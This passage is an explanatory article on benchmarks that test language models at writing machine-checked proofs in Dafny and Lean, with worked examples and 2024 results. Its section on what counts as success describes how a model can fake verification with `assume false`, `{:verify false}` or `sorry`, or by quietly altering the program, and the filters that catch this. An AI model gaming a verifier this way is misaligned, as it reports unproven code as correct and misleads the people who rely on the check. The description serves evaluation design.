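# DafnyBench, miniCodeProps and other small benchmarks for proving programs correct

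## What does it take to prove that a program is correct?

Small verification benchmarks test whether a language model can write a computer-checkable proof that a short program does what it should. Two early ones are *DafnyBench*, by Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024), on which the best model of that year solved 68% of the tasks, and *miniCodeProps*, by Lohn and Welleck (2024), on which the best model solved 37%. Newer systems have beaten most of the low scores reported in 2024 and 2025.

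A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, whereas a proof covers every permitted input. In Java, whose standard integers have 32 bits, a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n returns the correct total for every n up to 65,535. At n = 65,536 the total no longer fits, and the loop returns a negative number. Testing the first ten thousand values would not reveal this error. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (Faria and Abreu, 2023) repeats the old maxim that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a security flaw in Bash, a Unix command shell, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

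Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which describe the results. The caller must ensure that the preconditions hold, and the program must then satisfy the postconditions. A verifier is software that checks whether a proof, or a program containing proof annotations, shows that the program meets its specification.

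An accepted proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be too weak. The official guide to the Dafny language, *Getting Started with Dafny*, has a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A method that ignores its input and always returns 0 also meets that specification and passes the verifier. A rejection can mean either that the program violates its specification or that the verifier failed to find a proof that exists. DafnyBench consists of programs that Dafny accepted with their original annotations in place, so a model's failure there means that it has not supplied what the verifier needs, never that the program is wrong.

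### A loop in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes most of the proof work to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The Dafny version of the summing loop, shown below, is nearly the same as the program that *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses as its illustration.

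```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

`requires` marks the precondition and `ensures` marks the postcondition, s = n(n + 1)/2. Dafny uses `:=` for assignment and `==` for equality. The two `invariant` lines are annotations, which help the verifier and have no effect when the program runs.

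Suppose first that the invariants are missing. For n = 3, we can follow the loop by hand and see that s takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6, and 3 · 4 / 2 is 6. The verifier can't check every case this way, because n could be any number and the loop could run any number of times. Instead, it reasons about one arbitrary pass. According to Dafny's FAQ, at the start of that pass the verifier gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value, and assumes only what the invariants state about those values. Without invariants, it can assume nothing about s. After the loop, it therefore can't rule out a state such as n = 3, i = 3, s = 100, in which the postcondition is false. So Dafny reports an error, although the program is correct.

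A loop invariant is a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. According to Purdue's lecture slides *Loop Invariants and Introduction to Dafny* (2025), an invariant must follow from the precondition, each pass must preserve it, and it must be strong enough when the loop ends to imply the postcondition. The two invariants of the summing loop meet all three requirements.

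At entry, i = 0 and s = 0. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n holds, and 0 · 1 / 2 = 0 agrees with s.

For the pass, take any state that satisfies the invariants and in which the loop still has work to do, so that i < n. Write k for the current value of i. Then s = k(k + 1)/2. The body raises i to k + 1 and adds this number to s, so the new value is

s = k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

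That is the invariant for s again, with k + 1 in place of k. The bounds on i also still hold, since k < n implies k + 1 ≤ n for whole numbers. For example, a pass that begins with i = 2 and s = 3 ends with i = 3 and s = 6.

When the loop exits, its condition is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant also includes i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in s = i(i + 1)/2 gives the postcondition, s = n(n + 1)/2.

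Small changes to the invariants break the proof. Without the bound i ≤ n, the verifier cannot rule out that i has exceeded n, so it cannot use the equation for s to conclude anything about n. The stricter bound i < n also fails, because the last pass raises i to n. Dafny must also prove that the loop stops, which it does here without help because n − i shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below 0.

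The SMT solver does the algebra in all these steps. In ten case studies by Faria and Abreu, with 1,222 lines of code, Dafny generated 2,922 proof obligations, the individual formulas that have to hold, and took an average of 24 milliseconds for each. But Dafny does not infer loop invariants of this kind, so the user has to write them. That matters for DafnyBench because 600 of its 782 programs contain loops, according to *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026).

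Sometimes the solver also needs an assertion, a statement that some fact holds at a given point in the code. Assertions can look obvious. Faria and Abreu created an array with the contents 9, 3, 6, 9, and then had to assert that its contents were 9, 3, 6, 9 before Dafny would verify a test of their sorting method. The length of a program doesn't predict the length of its proof. They wrote Kahn's algorithm, which puts the nodes of a graph in order, in six lines, but its proof took seven auxiliary lemmas.

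### A list in Lean

The argument about the loop is a form of mathematical induction, which shows that a statement holds at the start and that every further step preserves it. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, the user writes out such arguments and a small kernel checks every step of the proof.

A list in Lean is either empty, written `[]`, or a first element `a` followed by a shorter list `as`, written `a :: as`. The operator `++` joins two lists. The claim to prove is that the length of `xs ++ ys` equals the length of `xs` plus the length of `ys`. Proving this is a standard exercise, and *Proofs of the equality length(xs ++ ys) = length(xs) + length(ys)* (2024) contains twelve Lean proofs.

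In words, the proof goes by induction on `xs`. The base case is the empty list. Joining `[]` and `ys` gives `ys`, and 0 plus the length of `ys` is the length of `ys`. For the induction step, assume that the claim holds for some list `as`. This assumption is the induction hypothesis. Now put one element in front. The joined list grows by one, the first of the two separate lists also grows by one, and so the two sides of the equation stay equal. Since every list arises from `[]` by adding elements at the front, the claim holds for all lists. In Lean:

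```
theorem length_join {α : Type} (xs ys : List α) :
    (xs ++ ys).length = xs.length + ys.length := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => rw [List.nil_append, List.length_nil, Nat.zero_add]
  | cons a as ih =>
    rw [List.cons_append, List.length_cons, ih, List.length_cons]
    omega
```

The words `induction`, `rw` and `omega` are tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of a proof or calls an automatic procedure. It works on a goal, which is a statement still to prove together with the assumptions available for it. According to Lean's textbook *Functional Programming in Lean*, a tactic either fails or replaces the goal with zero or more new goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Here `induction` splits the claim into the base case (`nil`) and the induction step (`cons`), and gives the induction hypothesis the name `ih`. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with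 a known equation. Three rewrites settle the base case. In the induction step the goal changes like this:

| After | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| the start | `((a :: as) ++ ys).length = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `List.cons_append` | `(a :: (as ++ ys)).length = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `List.length_cons` | `(as ++ ys).length + 1 = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `ih` | `as.length + ys.length + 1 = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
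| `List.length_cons` | `as.length + ys.length + 1 = as.length + 1 + ys.length` |
| `omega` | nothing |

The last equation is plain arithmetic, which `omega` handles automatically. Users don't have to trust these tactics, because each one produces a complete proof in Lean's core logic. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, the kernel only checks such proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore can't turn a false statement into a theorem, though it can waste the user's time.

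An experienced user would not write any of this, because Lean's library already contains the theorem and the single tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal using known equations, finds it. This shortcut is unavailable when a program defines its own functions, because the library has no facts about them.

### Who writes what

A language model therefore has to do different work in different tools to prove the same kind of claim. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the model adds invariants and assertions to the program, and the SMT solver finds the individual proof steps. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) describes this as a division between the user's proof ingredients and the verifier's proof steps. In Lean, the model has to supply the proof.

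Dafny's approach is usually easier, but *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that SMT solvers handle only limited kinds of formulas and work as black boxes, so a proof can be brittle and a failed one is hard to diagnose. A failed Lean proof shows which goal is still open. The difference between the two systems is one of degree. Dafny users write lemmas by hand when the solver gets stuck, and the Lean project, according to Lean's manual, aims to combine its small kernel with the convenience of SMT-style automation.

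Benchmarks also differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. The work consists of writing the specification, the program and the proof.

| Benchmark | Verifier | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | specification and program | annotations |
| miniCodeProps | Lean | specification and program | proof |
| Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding benchmark | Dafny, Verus, Lean | specification | program and proof |
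| VERINA | Lean | a description in English, with or without the other parts | specification, program or proof, separately or together |

A score on one job tells little about the others. On VERINA in 2025 the strongest general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. (Those figures, too, are out of date.)

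Specifications are the hardest of the three to mark, because many different formulas can express the same intention. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from an array. Positions count from 0, so the right precondition is "k < size". For an array of five elements, "k < size − 1" wrongly excludes position 4, and "k < size + 1" wrongly admits position 5. VERINA's software first tries to prove that the model's specification agrees with the reference, and if it cannot, it uses test cases like these. A model that writes both the program and the specification could make the two identical, leaving nothing to prove, so in the combined task the proof must show that the program meets the reference specification.

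### Counting attempts

Models give different answers on different runs, and a score therefore depends on how many attempts they get. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k independent attempts solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that succeed. For one task,

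pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Say a model makes ten attempts at a proof and three succeed. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For pass@2, C(7, 2) = 21 of the C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, which gives 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. Pass@5 is about 92%. Calculating pass@2 directly from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7², gives 51%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut, which allows the same attempt to be drawn twice, gives a biased estimate.

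The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can matter more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues' best system for Python solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt each and 77.5% with a hundred. With ordinary code, someone still has to find a correct program among the hundred, whereas a verifier can pick out a valid proof.

A repair loop also makes several attempts, but each depends on the one before. In Bursuc and colleagues' version, the model fills in the missing text and a filter looks for known ways to cheat, such as Lean's placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Then the verifier runs. If either check fails, the model receives the failed file and the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts on most tasks. Ye and colleagues compared repair with independent attempts on Lean proofs and found that repair did better for the same number of model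 calls. They label both results pass@k, so the label does not show which procedure produced a figure.

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus verified 68% of the programs in DafnyBench, with up to ten attempts and Dafny's error messages between them. Breen and colleagues report that two years later Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of the same programs in a single attempt with no feedback. Gemini's result is therefore better compared with the best models' first-try success rate in 2024, which was about 54%.

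## What does DafnyBench test, and how did models do in 2024?

DafnyBench contains 782 programs. Loughridge and colleagues took 556 from GitHub, 62 from an earlier collection called Clover and 164 from another called dafny-synthesis. They wanted a larger benchmark because the two earlier collections held about 220 programs between them, while benchmarks for mathematical proof already held more than 100,000 theorems.

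### Two earlier collections

In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote 60 small programs of textbook difficulty, each with a single method, to test a filter for faulty code. The filter compares a program's code, specification and English description. Dafny checks the code against the specification. In five further checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three parts from another, and the filter tests whether the result matches the original. With up to ten tries at each check, the filter accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 deliberately incorrect versions. DafnyBench uses Clover's programs but not its filter.

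The dafny-synthesis collection began as a set of basic Python exercises. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) produced verified Dafny solutions to 153 of them, 50 by hand and 103 with GPT-4. The 50 handwritten solutions took two people about 220 hours, more than four hours per exercise, even though they had the Python solutions. Dafny accepted all 50, but the Clover filter later detected faults in six. In five, the English description contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth the postconditions were too weak.

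Loughridge and colleagues see a possible bias in the GPT-4 solutions, since they exclude problems that GPT-4 could not verify. The GitHub programs, which people wrote and verified, help offset this.

### From 15,000 files to 556

Loughridge and colleagues downloaded every public Dafny file that GitHub held up to the end of 2023, about 15,000 in all, and then removed copies. (Models may have seen the same public files in training, a problem known as contamination.) Their script treats a file as a set of short runs of adjacent symbols. For two files A and B, it estimates how much the sets overlap:

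J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If each file has 80 different runs and they share 60, there are 100 different runs in total and J is 0.6. The script's threshold is 0.5, so it would treat these two files as copies. Removing copies left about 5,000 files. Some near-duplicates seem to have remained, because Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, kept near-duplicates together when they split DafnyBench into training and test programs.

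Loughridge and colleagues then ran Dafny 4.3.0 on each remaining file and discarded the files that it rejected or that belonged to Clover, which left 1,112. Misu and colleagues mention that Dafny 4.0 broke compatibility with older code in March 2023, so some of the rejected files may have been correct when they were written.

The last step halved the set by removing 556 files that lacked a postcondition, lacked any assertion or invariant, or both. Of these, 374 had no postcondition and 459 had no assertion or invariant, so 277 must have failed both conditions (374 + 459 − 556). Requiring a postcondition matters because a program is easy to verify if it doesn't have to meet one. When Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a short description of each exercise, Dafny accepted its solutions to 104 of 178 exercises, but 48 of those solutions had no postcondition.

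The resulting programs are short, averaging 1,916 characters, of which 261 are annotations. The longest has 28,736 characters. On average, a program has about two methods, one function (a mathematical definition that specifications can use) and 1.4 lemmas. Ma and colleagues put the median specification at 16 lines, with one precondition and two postconditions. *DafnyPro* reports an average of 53 lines per program for the whole benchmark and about 19 for each of the two older collections, which implies about 66 for the GitHub programs. Many of the GitHub programs seem to be coursework, judging by repository names such as "dafny-exercises" and "Formal-Methods-Project".

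### Filling in the annotations

For each task, Loughridge and colleagues delete all the assertions and loop invariants, which they call hints, from the body of a program but keep the specification and lemmas. They don't mark where the deleted lines were, because doing so would make the task easier and less realistic. The model must return the complete program with enough annotations for Dafny to accept it. The annotations can differ from the originals, and the prompt asks for "the strongest possible annotations".

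One program in the benchmark searches a sorted array for a number x. It looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain x, and repeats. This is the stripped version, with some names changed:

```
predicate Sorted(s: array<int>)
  reads s
{
  forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < s.Length ==> s[p] <= s[q]
}

method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures 0 <= r < a.Length ==> a[r] == x
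  ensures r == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while lo <= hi
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > x { hi := mid - 1; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies". The postconditions require that if the result r is a position in the array, x is at that position, and if r is −1, x is not in the array.

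The program is correct, but Dafny reports two errors. It cannot prove that `mid` is a valid index at `a[mid]`, or that the postcondition holds at `return -1`. As with the summing loop, Dafny treats `lo` and `hi` as arbitrary at the start of each pass because invariants are missing. In an array of five elements, it must therefore allow for values such as 40 and 60, which would make `mid` 50. After the loop, it can use only the fact that `lo` is greater than `hi`, which implies nothing about `x`.

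Two restored lines under the `while` remove both errors:

```
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi + 1 <= a.Length
    invariant x !in a[..lo] && x !in a[hi + 1..]
```

Here `a[..lo]` is the part of the array before position `lo`, `a[hi + 1..]` is the part after position `hi`, and `!in` means "does not occur in". In other words, x is in neither of the parts that the search has discarded. Take the array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13 and search for 6:

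| Pass | `lo` | `hi` | `mid` | `a[mid]` | Positions discarded after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | all |

The general argument is the same. Before the loop, both discarded parts are empty, so x is in neither. If a pass finds that `a[mid]` is smaller than x, every element before it is also smaller than x because the array is sorted, so the program can safely discard them all, including `a[mid]`, by setting `lo` to `mid + 1`. The case in which `a[mid]` is larger works the same way from the other end. The bounds on `lo` and `hi` ensure that `mid`, which lies between them, is a valid position. When the loop ends, `lo` is greater than `hi` but at most `hi + 1`, so it equals `hi + 1`. The discarded parts now cover the whole array, and x is in neither, as the postcondition requires.

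This specification is weaker than it looks, like that of the absolute-value method in the Dafny guide. A method that always returned −2 would satisfy both postconditions, because −2 is neither a position in the array nor −1. A model can't exploit this weakness on DafnyBench, because the benchmark supplies the program.

Correct invariants are sometimes not enough. Another program, `only_once`, counts how often a key occurs in an array and reports whether the count is exactly 1. Ma and colleagues print a successful repair of it by a model from 2026. The first attempt included an invariant that the count never exceeds 1, which is false for an array that contains the key twice. Dafny reported that the loop did not maintain it. The model replaced this line with one that linked the count to the method's result. All the invariants were now correct, but Dafny still rejected the program. The program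 passed on the fourth attempt, after the model added an assertion that the loop had gone through the whole array. In *DafnyPro*'s solution, this assertion is `a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, which says that the array equals the slice of itself from the start to its full length.

### What counts as a success

An answer passes only if Dafny accepts the program, the model has kept all the preconditions and postconditions, and the answer does not contain `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

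The banned phrases let code pass the verifier without a proof. `assume false` makes Dafny accept a false statement as given, and every later proof obligation follows from it. `{:verify false}` makes Dafny skip the method. When Loughridge and colleagues added either phrase to the binary search with its invariants missing, Dafny reported "3 verified, 0 errors", the same as for the genuine solution. A benchmark therefore cannot rely on the verifier's output alone.

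None of the three conditions requires the program's code to stay the same. The prompt forbids changes to the given lines, but a model could still change the program to make it easier to prove. In one example from *DafnyPro*, a model changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a`. To catch such changes, DafnyPro's diff-checker strips the annotations from each answer and compares the rest with the original program. According to *DafnyPro*, DafnyBench's own checks were unreliable and missed some changes of this kind, so the 2024 scores may include some false successes.

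An error in the benchmark's construction made some programs harder to solve. The script that removed the annotations sometimes deleted only the first line of a multi-line invariant, and the leftover lines made the program invalid. *DafnyPro* reports 70 such programs among the 782. To solve one, a model first had to restore the missing line or delete the leftover ones, and the prompt forbade deleting them. Repairing the 70 programs raised the scores of two later Claude models by 3.6 and 4.0 percentage points, or about 30 programs each.

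### The results

Loughridge and colleagues tested five models in 2024. Each model had up to ten attempts at each program and received Dafny's error messages between attempts. The temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was 0.3. They limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) because one of the models could not write more. This limit was probably too low for a few programs. At roughly four characters per token, it allows about 16,000 characters, and the longest program is almost twice that length.

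| Model | Success on all 782 programs | Estimated success on programs that need annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 28.0% | 2% |
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |

Breen and colleagues had surpassed these scores by mid-2026, reaching 92.7%. The margins in the middle column are 1.6 to 1.8 points, about one standard error for 782 programs, so the half-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is too small to show which model is better.

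The bottom row matters for reading all the others. Dafny accepted 26.9% of the stripped programs as they stood, so a model could "solve" them by returning them unchanged. By source, these were 113 of the 556 GitHub programs (20%), 23 of the 62 from Clover (37%) and 72 of the 164 from dafny-synthesis (44%). (The three counts add up to 208, or 26.6%, which is two programs short of the figure in the table.)

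Many of these programs probably have no loop, and so need no invariant. *DafnyPro* reports that only 79 of the 164 dafny-synthesis programs have loops. One Clover program multiplies its input by 3, and its postcondition is that the result equals 3 times the input. But only 182 programs in the whole benchmark have no loop, so at least 26 programs with loops also passed unaided. *DAISY* (2025), a paper on inferring missing assertions, offers a partial explanation. Many assertions in DafnyBench act as small tests, such as a check that a method gives the right answer for one input. Deleting such an assertion removes the only thing that needed proof.

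To estimate how well a model annotates, we can leave out the programs that pass unaided. For Claude 3 Opus,

(67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9) = 40.9 / 73.1 ≈ 56%.

Claude solved about 530 programs, but Dafny accepted about 210 of those with no help. Claude therefore solved about 320 of the 572 programs that needed annotations.

The 56% rate is the lowest consistent with the published scores, because it assumes that Claude succeeded on all 210 programs that needed nothing added. Claude may have failed on some of these, since Dafny rejects a program if the model adds a false invariant to it. In that case, more of Claude's 530 successes came from the harder programs. If it failed on ten of the 210, for instance, its success rate on the rest would be 58%.

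The correction lowers the weaker models' scores most. GPT-3.5 Turbo falls from 44% to 23%, and CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, falls to almost zero. Loughridge and colleagues likewise report that CodeLlama sometimes copied or slightly changed programs that already passed, but failed to annotate those that did not.

### Retries, length and annotations

The same correction, which counts only the programs that needed annotations, lowers the best models' first-attempt success rate from about 54% to about 37%. Without the correction, the success rate levelled off near 65% after about five attempts. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that later retries helped little because the models made poor use of the error messages or struggled with the underlying task.

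We can't tell which it was from the curve alone. The model retries only the programs it has failed on so far, which are harder on average, so the gains would shrink even if it used the error messages well. Comparing these results with ten fresh attempts made without error messages would show how much the messages helped.

Success also fell as programs got longer and as the deleted annotations took up more text. Longer programs have more to prove, and their variables and methods depend on each other in more ways. But part of the trend is probably due to programs that verify without the deleted annotations. The programs from Clover and dafny-synthesis are the shortest on average and the most likely to verify this way, which raises every model's score on short programs. Longer programs also tend to have more annotations, so the two trends are not independent evidence about what makes a task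 hard.

### What the task leaves out

DafnyBench gives the model the program. Ma and colleagues made a harder task from the same material by deleting the bodies of methods and lemmas, which gave them 750 tasks in which the model writes both the code and its proof. Because all the programs in DafnyBench are correct, it does not test whether a model can recognise when wrong code makes a proof impossible.

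The model also does not write the specification. Loughridge and colleagues list this as a limitation, and call translating ordinary language into formal specifications a demanding and crucial skill. They suggest testing whether a specification accepts examples of right behaviour and rejects examples of wrong behaviour, but point out that it is difficult to make sure the examples capture what the ordinary-language description means.

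Finally, every program fits in a single file and uses no external libraries, so a model is given all the relevant definitions and never has to search a larger project for a lemma. Loughridge and colleagues propose adding multi-file GitHub programs as one way to extend the benchmark.

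## What does miniCodeProps test, and how did models do in 2024?

Like DafnyBench, miniCodeProps gives a model a program and its specification, but the model has to write a complete proof in Lean. Each of the 201 tasks is to prove a single statement about short functions that, for example, join, filter or sort lists. Lohn and Welleck regard such tasks as the least that an automated prover should manage. They kept the number small because a prover may call its language model many times for each task. The best of their three provers solved 75 tasks.

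### From Haskell to Lean

The tasks come from Tons of Inductive Problems (TIP), a collection for comparing software that finds proofs by induction. Claessen, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *TIP*, introduced it with 340 problems, at a time when such software did not use language models. One of the problems is to prove that

`drop n (map f xs) = map f (drop n xs)`.

Here `map f` applies the function f to every element of a list, and `drop n` removes the first n elements. Doubling every number in [3, 4, 5] and then dropping the first gives [8, 10], and so does dropping the first number and then doubling the rest.

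Lohn and Welleck left out the TIP files that were mainly about mathematics. They translated three others by hand from Haskell, a functional programming language. Of the resulting 201 statements, 169 are about lists, 24 about natural numbers, 5 about binary trees and 3 about heaps, trees that keep the smallest number at the top.

The translation also created new tasks. Unlike Haskell, Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive function always stops. Lean can generate this proof automatically in simple cases, but not for four of the sorting algorithms, so Lohn and Welleck wrote and proved 28 termination lemmas for them. They then removed the proofs and added the lemmas to the benchmark.

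| Group | Tasks | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medley | 110 | easy | Inserting a number into a list makes it one element longer |
| Termination lemmas | 28 | medium | Removing the top of a heap and merging the rest leaves fewer elements |
| Sorting | 63 | hard | Heapsort returns an ordered list |

The labels are estimates for whole groups. Lohn and Welleck say that proving an easy property typically takes one induction and one or two theorems from the library. They expect the other proofs to be at least tens of lines long and take a programmer hours.

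The results list 86 easy tasks and 115 others, a different split from the one in the table of contents. The dataset's history probably explains the gap of 24. The first version of miniCodeProps, from June 2024, had 177 tasks, 86 of them easy. The latest change to the data on Hugging Face, which hosts it, is titled "extra 24 properties from TIP". The paper groups tasks by name, and only those named `prop_1` to `prop_86` count as easy. So the 24 additions seem to be counted as easy in the table of contents but among the 115 others in the results.

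### An easy property: inserting a number

The function `ins` puts a number into a list, just before the first element that is larger. Inserting 6 into 2, 5, 7 gives 2, 5, 6, 7. In Lean, with some names changed:

```
def ins : Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | a, [] => [a]
  | a, b :: bs => if a < b then a :: b :: bs else b :: ins a bs
```

The first case covers the empty list. In the second, the list starts with `b`. If `a` is smaller than `b`, the function puts `a` in front and stops. Otherwise it keeps `b` where it is and inserts `a` into the rest.

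The task is to prove that the new list is one element longer than the old one. Since `ins` is not in Mathlib, Lean's large community library, a prover has to work from the definition. GPT-4 found this proof, here with the names adapted:

```
theorem length_ins (a : Nat) (l : List Nat) :
    (ins a l).length = l.length + 1 := by
  induction l with
  | nil => simp [ins]
  | cons b bs ih =>
    simp [ins]
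    split_ifs with h
    · simp
    · simp [ih]
```

In the base case, `simp [ins]` closes the goal by applying the definition of `ins`. Inserting `a` into `[]` gives `[a]`, which has length 1, and the right-hand side is 0 + 1.

In the induction step the list is `b :: bs`, and the induction hypothesis `ih` is that the claim holds for `bs`:

`(ins a bs).length = bs.length + 1`.

The next `simp [ins]` replaces `ins a (b :: bs)` with its definition, so that the goal becomes, in essence,

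`(if a < b then a :: b :: bs else b :: ins a bs).length = bs.length + 1 + 1`.

Lean cannot count the elements while the `if` is there, because the condition determines which list is used. The tactic `split_ifs` makes one goal for each case and records the condition under the name `h`.

If `a < b`, the goal is `(a :: b :: bs).length = bs.length + 1 + 1`. The list on the left is `bs` with two elements in front, so `simp` can prove the goal without the induction hypothesis.

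If not, the goal is `(b :: ins a bs).length = bs.length + 1 + 1`. The left side is one more than the length of `ins a bs`. By the induction hypothesis, that length is `bs.length + 1`, so the two sides are equal. This is why the last line passes `ih` to `simp`.

GPT-4 used the same idea in another attempt at the same task, but the proof failed because it wrote `byCases` instead of the Lean tactic `by_cases` and then used the wrong syntax in some lines. Lohn and Welleck found that correcting these mistakes by hand was enough to complete the proof. When a prover writes whole proofs, a single mistake like this makes the attempt fail, which is one reason why many attempts help.

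Some easy properties need more thought about the induction. `zip` pairs up the elements of two lists, and `prop_84` states that zipping `xs` with the joined list `ys ++ zs` gives the same result as splitting `xs` at the length of `ys`, zipping the first part with `ys` and the rest with `zs`, and joining the results. If `xs` is 1, 2, 3, 4, `ys` is a, b, and `zs` is c, d, e, both sides equal (1, a), (2, b), (3, c), (4, d).

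The natural proof is by induction on `ys`. Each step removes the first element of both `ys` and `xs`, so the induction hypothesis has to hold for the shortened `xs`. In one failed attempt, GPT-4 wrote `induction ys`, which gives a hypothesis about only the original `xs`. Its successful attempt began with `induction ys generalizing xs`, which gives a hypothesis about every possible `xs`. The person or model writing the proof has to identify the need for `generalizing xs`.

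### A termination lemma

Lean requires functions to terminate because non-terminating definitions can lead to contradictions. If Lean accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1 as an ordinary equation, anyone could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. `ins` meets the requirement because each recursive call receives the list without its first element, and Lean can check that this list is shorter.

The last stage of heapsort is harder. A heap in miniCodeProps is either empty or a node with a number `x` and two smaller heaps, `p` and `q`. To list the numbers in order, the function `toList` outputs `x`, merges `p` and `q` into a new heap, and repeats. With simplified names:

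```
def toList : Heap → List Nat
  | .nil => []
  | .node p x q =>
    have _h := size_merge_lt p q x
    x :: toList (merge p q)
termination_by h => size h
```

The recursive call receives `merge p q`, which is not a part of the original heap. Lean can't tell from its form that it is any smaller. The last line therefore tells Lean to measure heaps by their number of elements, and the line with `have` supplies the termination lemma:

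`size (merge p q) < size (.node p x q)`.

Lohn and Welleck's proof takes a few lines. It uses an earlier lemma that merging neither loses nor adds elements, so the merged heap has `size p + size q` elements. The original heap had one more, the number `x` at the top. If `p` has four elements and `q` has two, the inequality to prove is 6 < 7. An automatic arithmetic tactic finishes the general case.

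The short proof requires the earlier lemma about merging. The models received the code and lemmas needed to state each task, and stating this one doesn't seem to require that lemma, so a model may have had to think of it and prove it too. Lohn and Welleck report that some of the 28 lemmas took people hours, and expect that a prover good at such lemmas would save its users a lot of tedious work.

### Four statements about heapsort

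The sorting tasks ask for similar facts about several algorithms. For heapsort, which the code calls `hsort`, there are four:

| Statement in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ordered (hsort xs) == True` | The result is in order |
| `count x (hsort xs) == count x xs` | Every number x occurs as often in the result as in the input |
| `isPermutation (hsort xs) xs == True` | The result is a rearrangement of the input |
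| `hsort xs == isort xs` | The result is the same as that of insertion sort |

The first two together say what sorting means. A function that always returned the empty list would also meet the first.

Lohn and Welleck count nine sorting algorithms. Four statements for each would make 36 tasks, not 63, so presumably several algorithms come in more than one version, as heapsort does. Claessen and colleagues offered the sorting problems as challenges in 2015 because, as far as they knew, no software had yet proved all of them automatically.

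GPT-4's attempt at the first statement fails early. After unfolding two definitions, it contains the line

`induction xs generalizing MyHeap with`

where `MyHeap` is the type of all heaps. As the proof about `zip` showed, `generalizing` makes an induction hypothesis hold for every value of a variable. A type that the program has defined is not a variable, so Lean rejects the line.

The rest of the proof would not have worked either. It twice brings in two lemmas about heaps, with three dots in place of their arguments and a comment calling the dots a placeholder. It never uses the lemmas afterwards, and they would not have helped, because both are about the number of elements in a heap and imply nothing about the order of those elements.

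GPT-4's proof omits the reason heapsort works, which is that the number at each node in a proper heap is no larger than any number below it. A proof could show that merging two proper heaps gives another, that the first stage of heapsort therefore builds a proper heap, and that `toList` outputs the numbers of a proper heap in order. GPT-4 tries induction on the input list, but adding a number to the front of the list can rearrange the heap, so knowing that heapsort works for the shorter list is of little direct use. Lohn and Welleck say that turning the attempt into a correct proof is "non-trivial", which seems to understate the difficulty.

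### Three provers

Two of the three provers in the main experiment used GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest general-purpose models. The simpler of the two had GPT-4o write 32 complete proofs for each task, and its score (pass@32) was the share of tasks with at least one correct proof.

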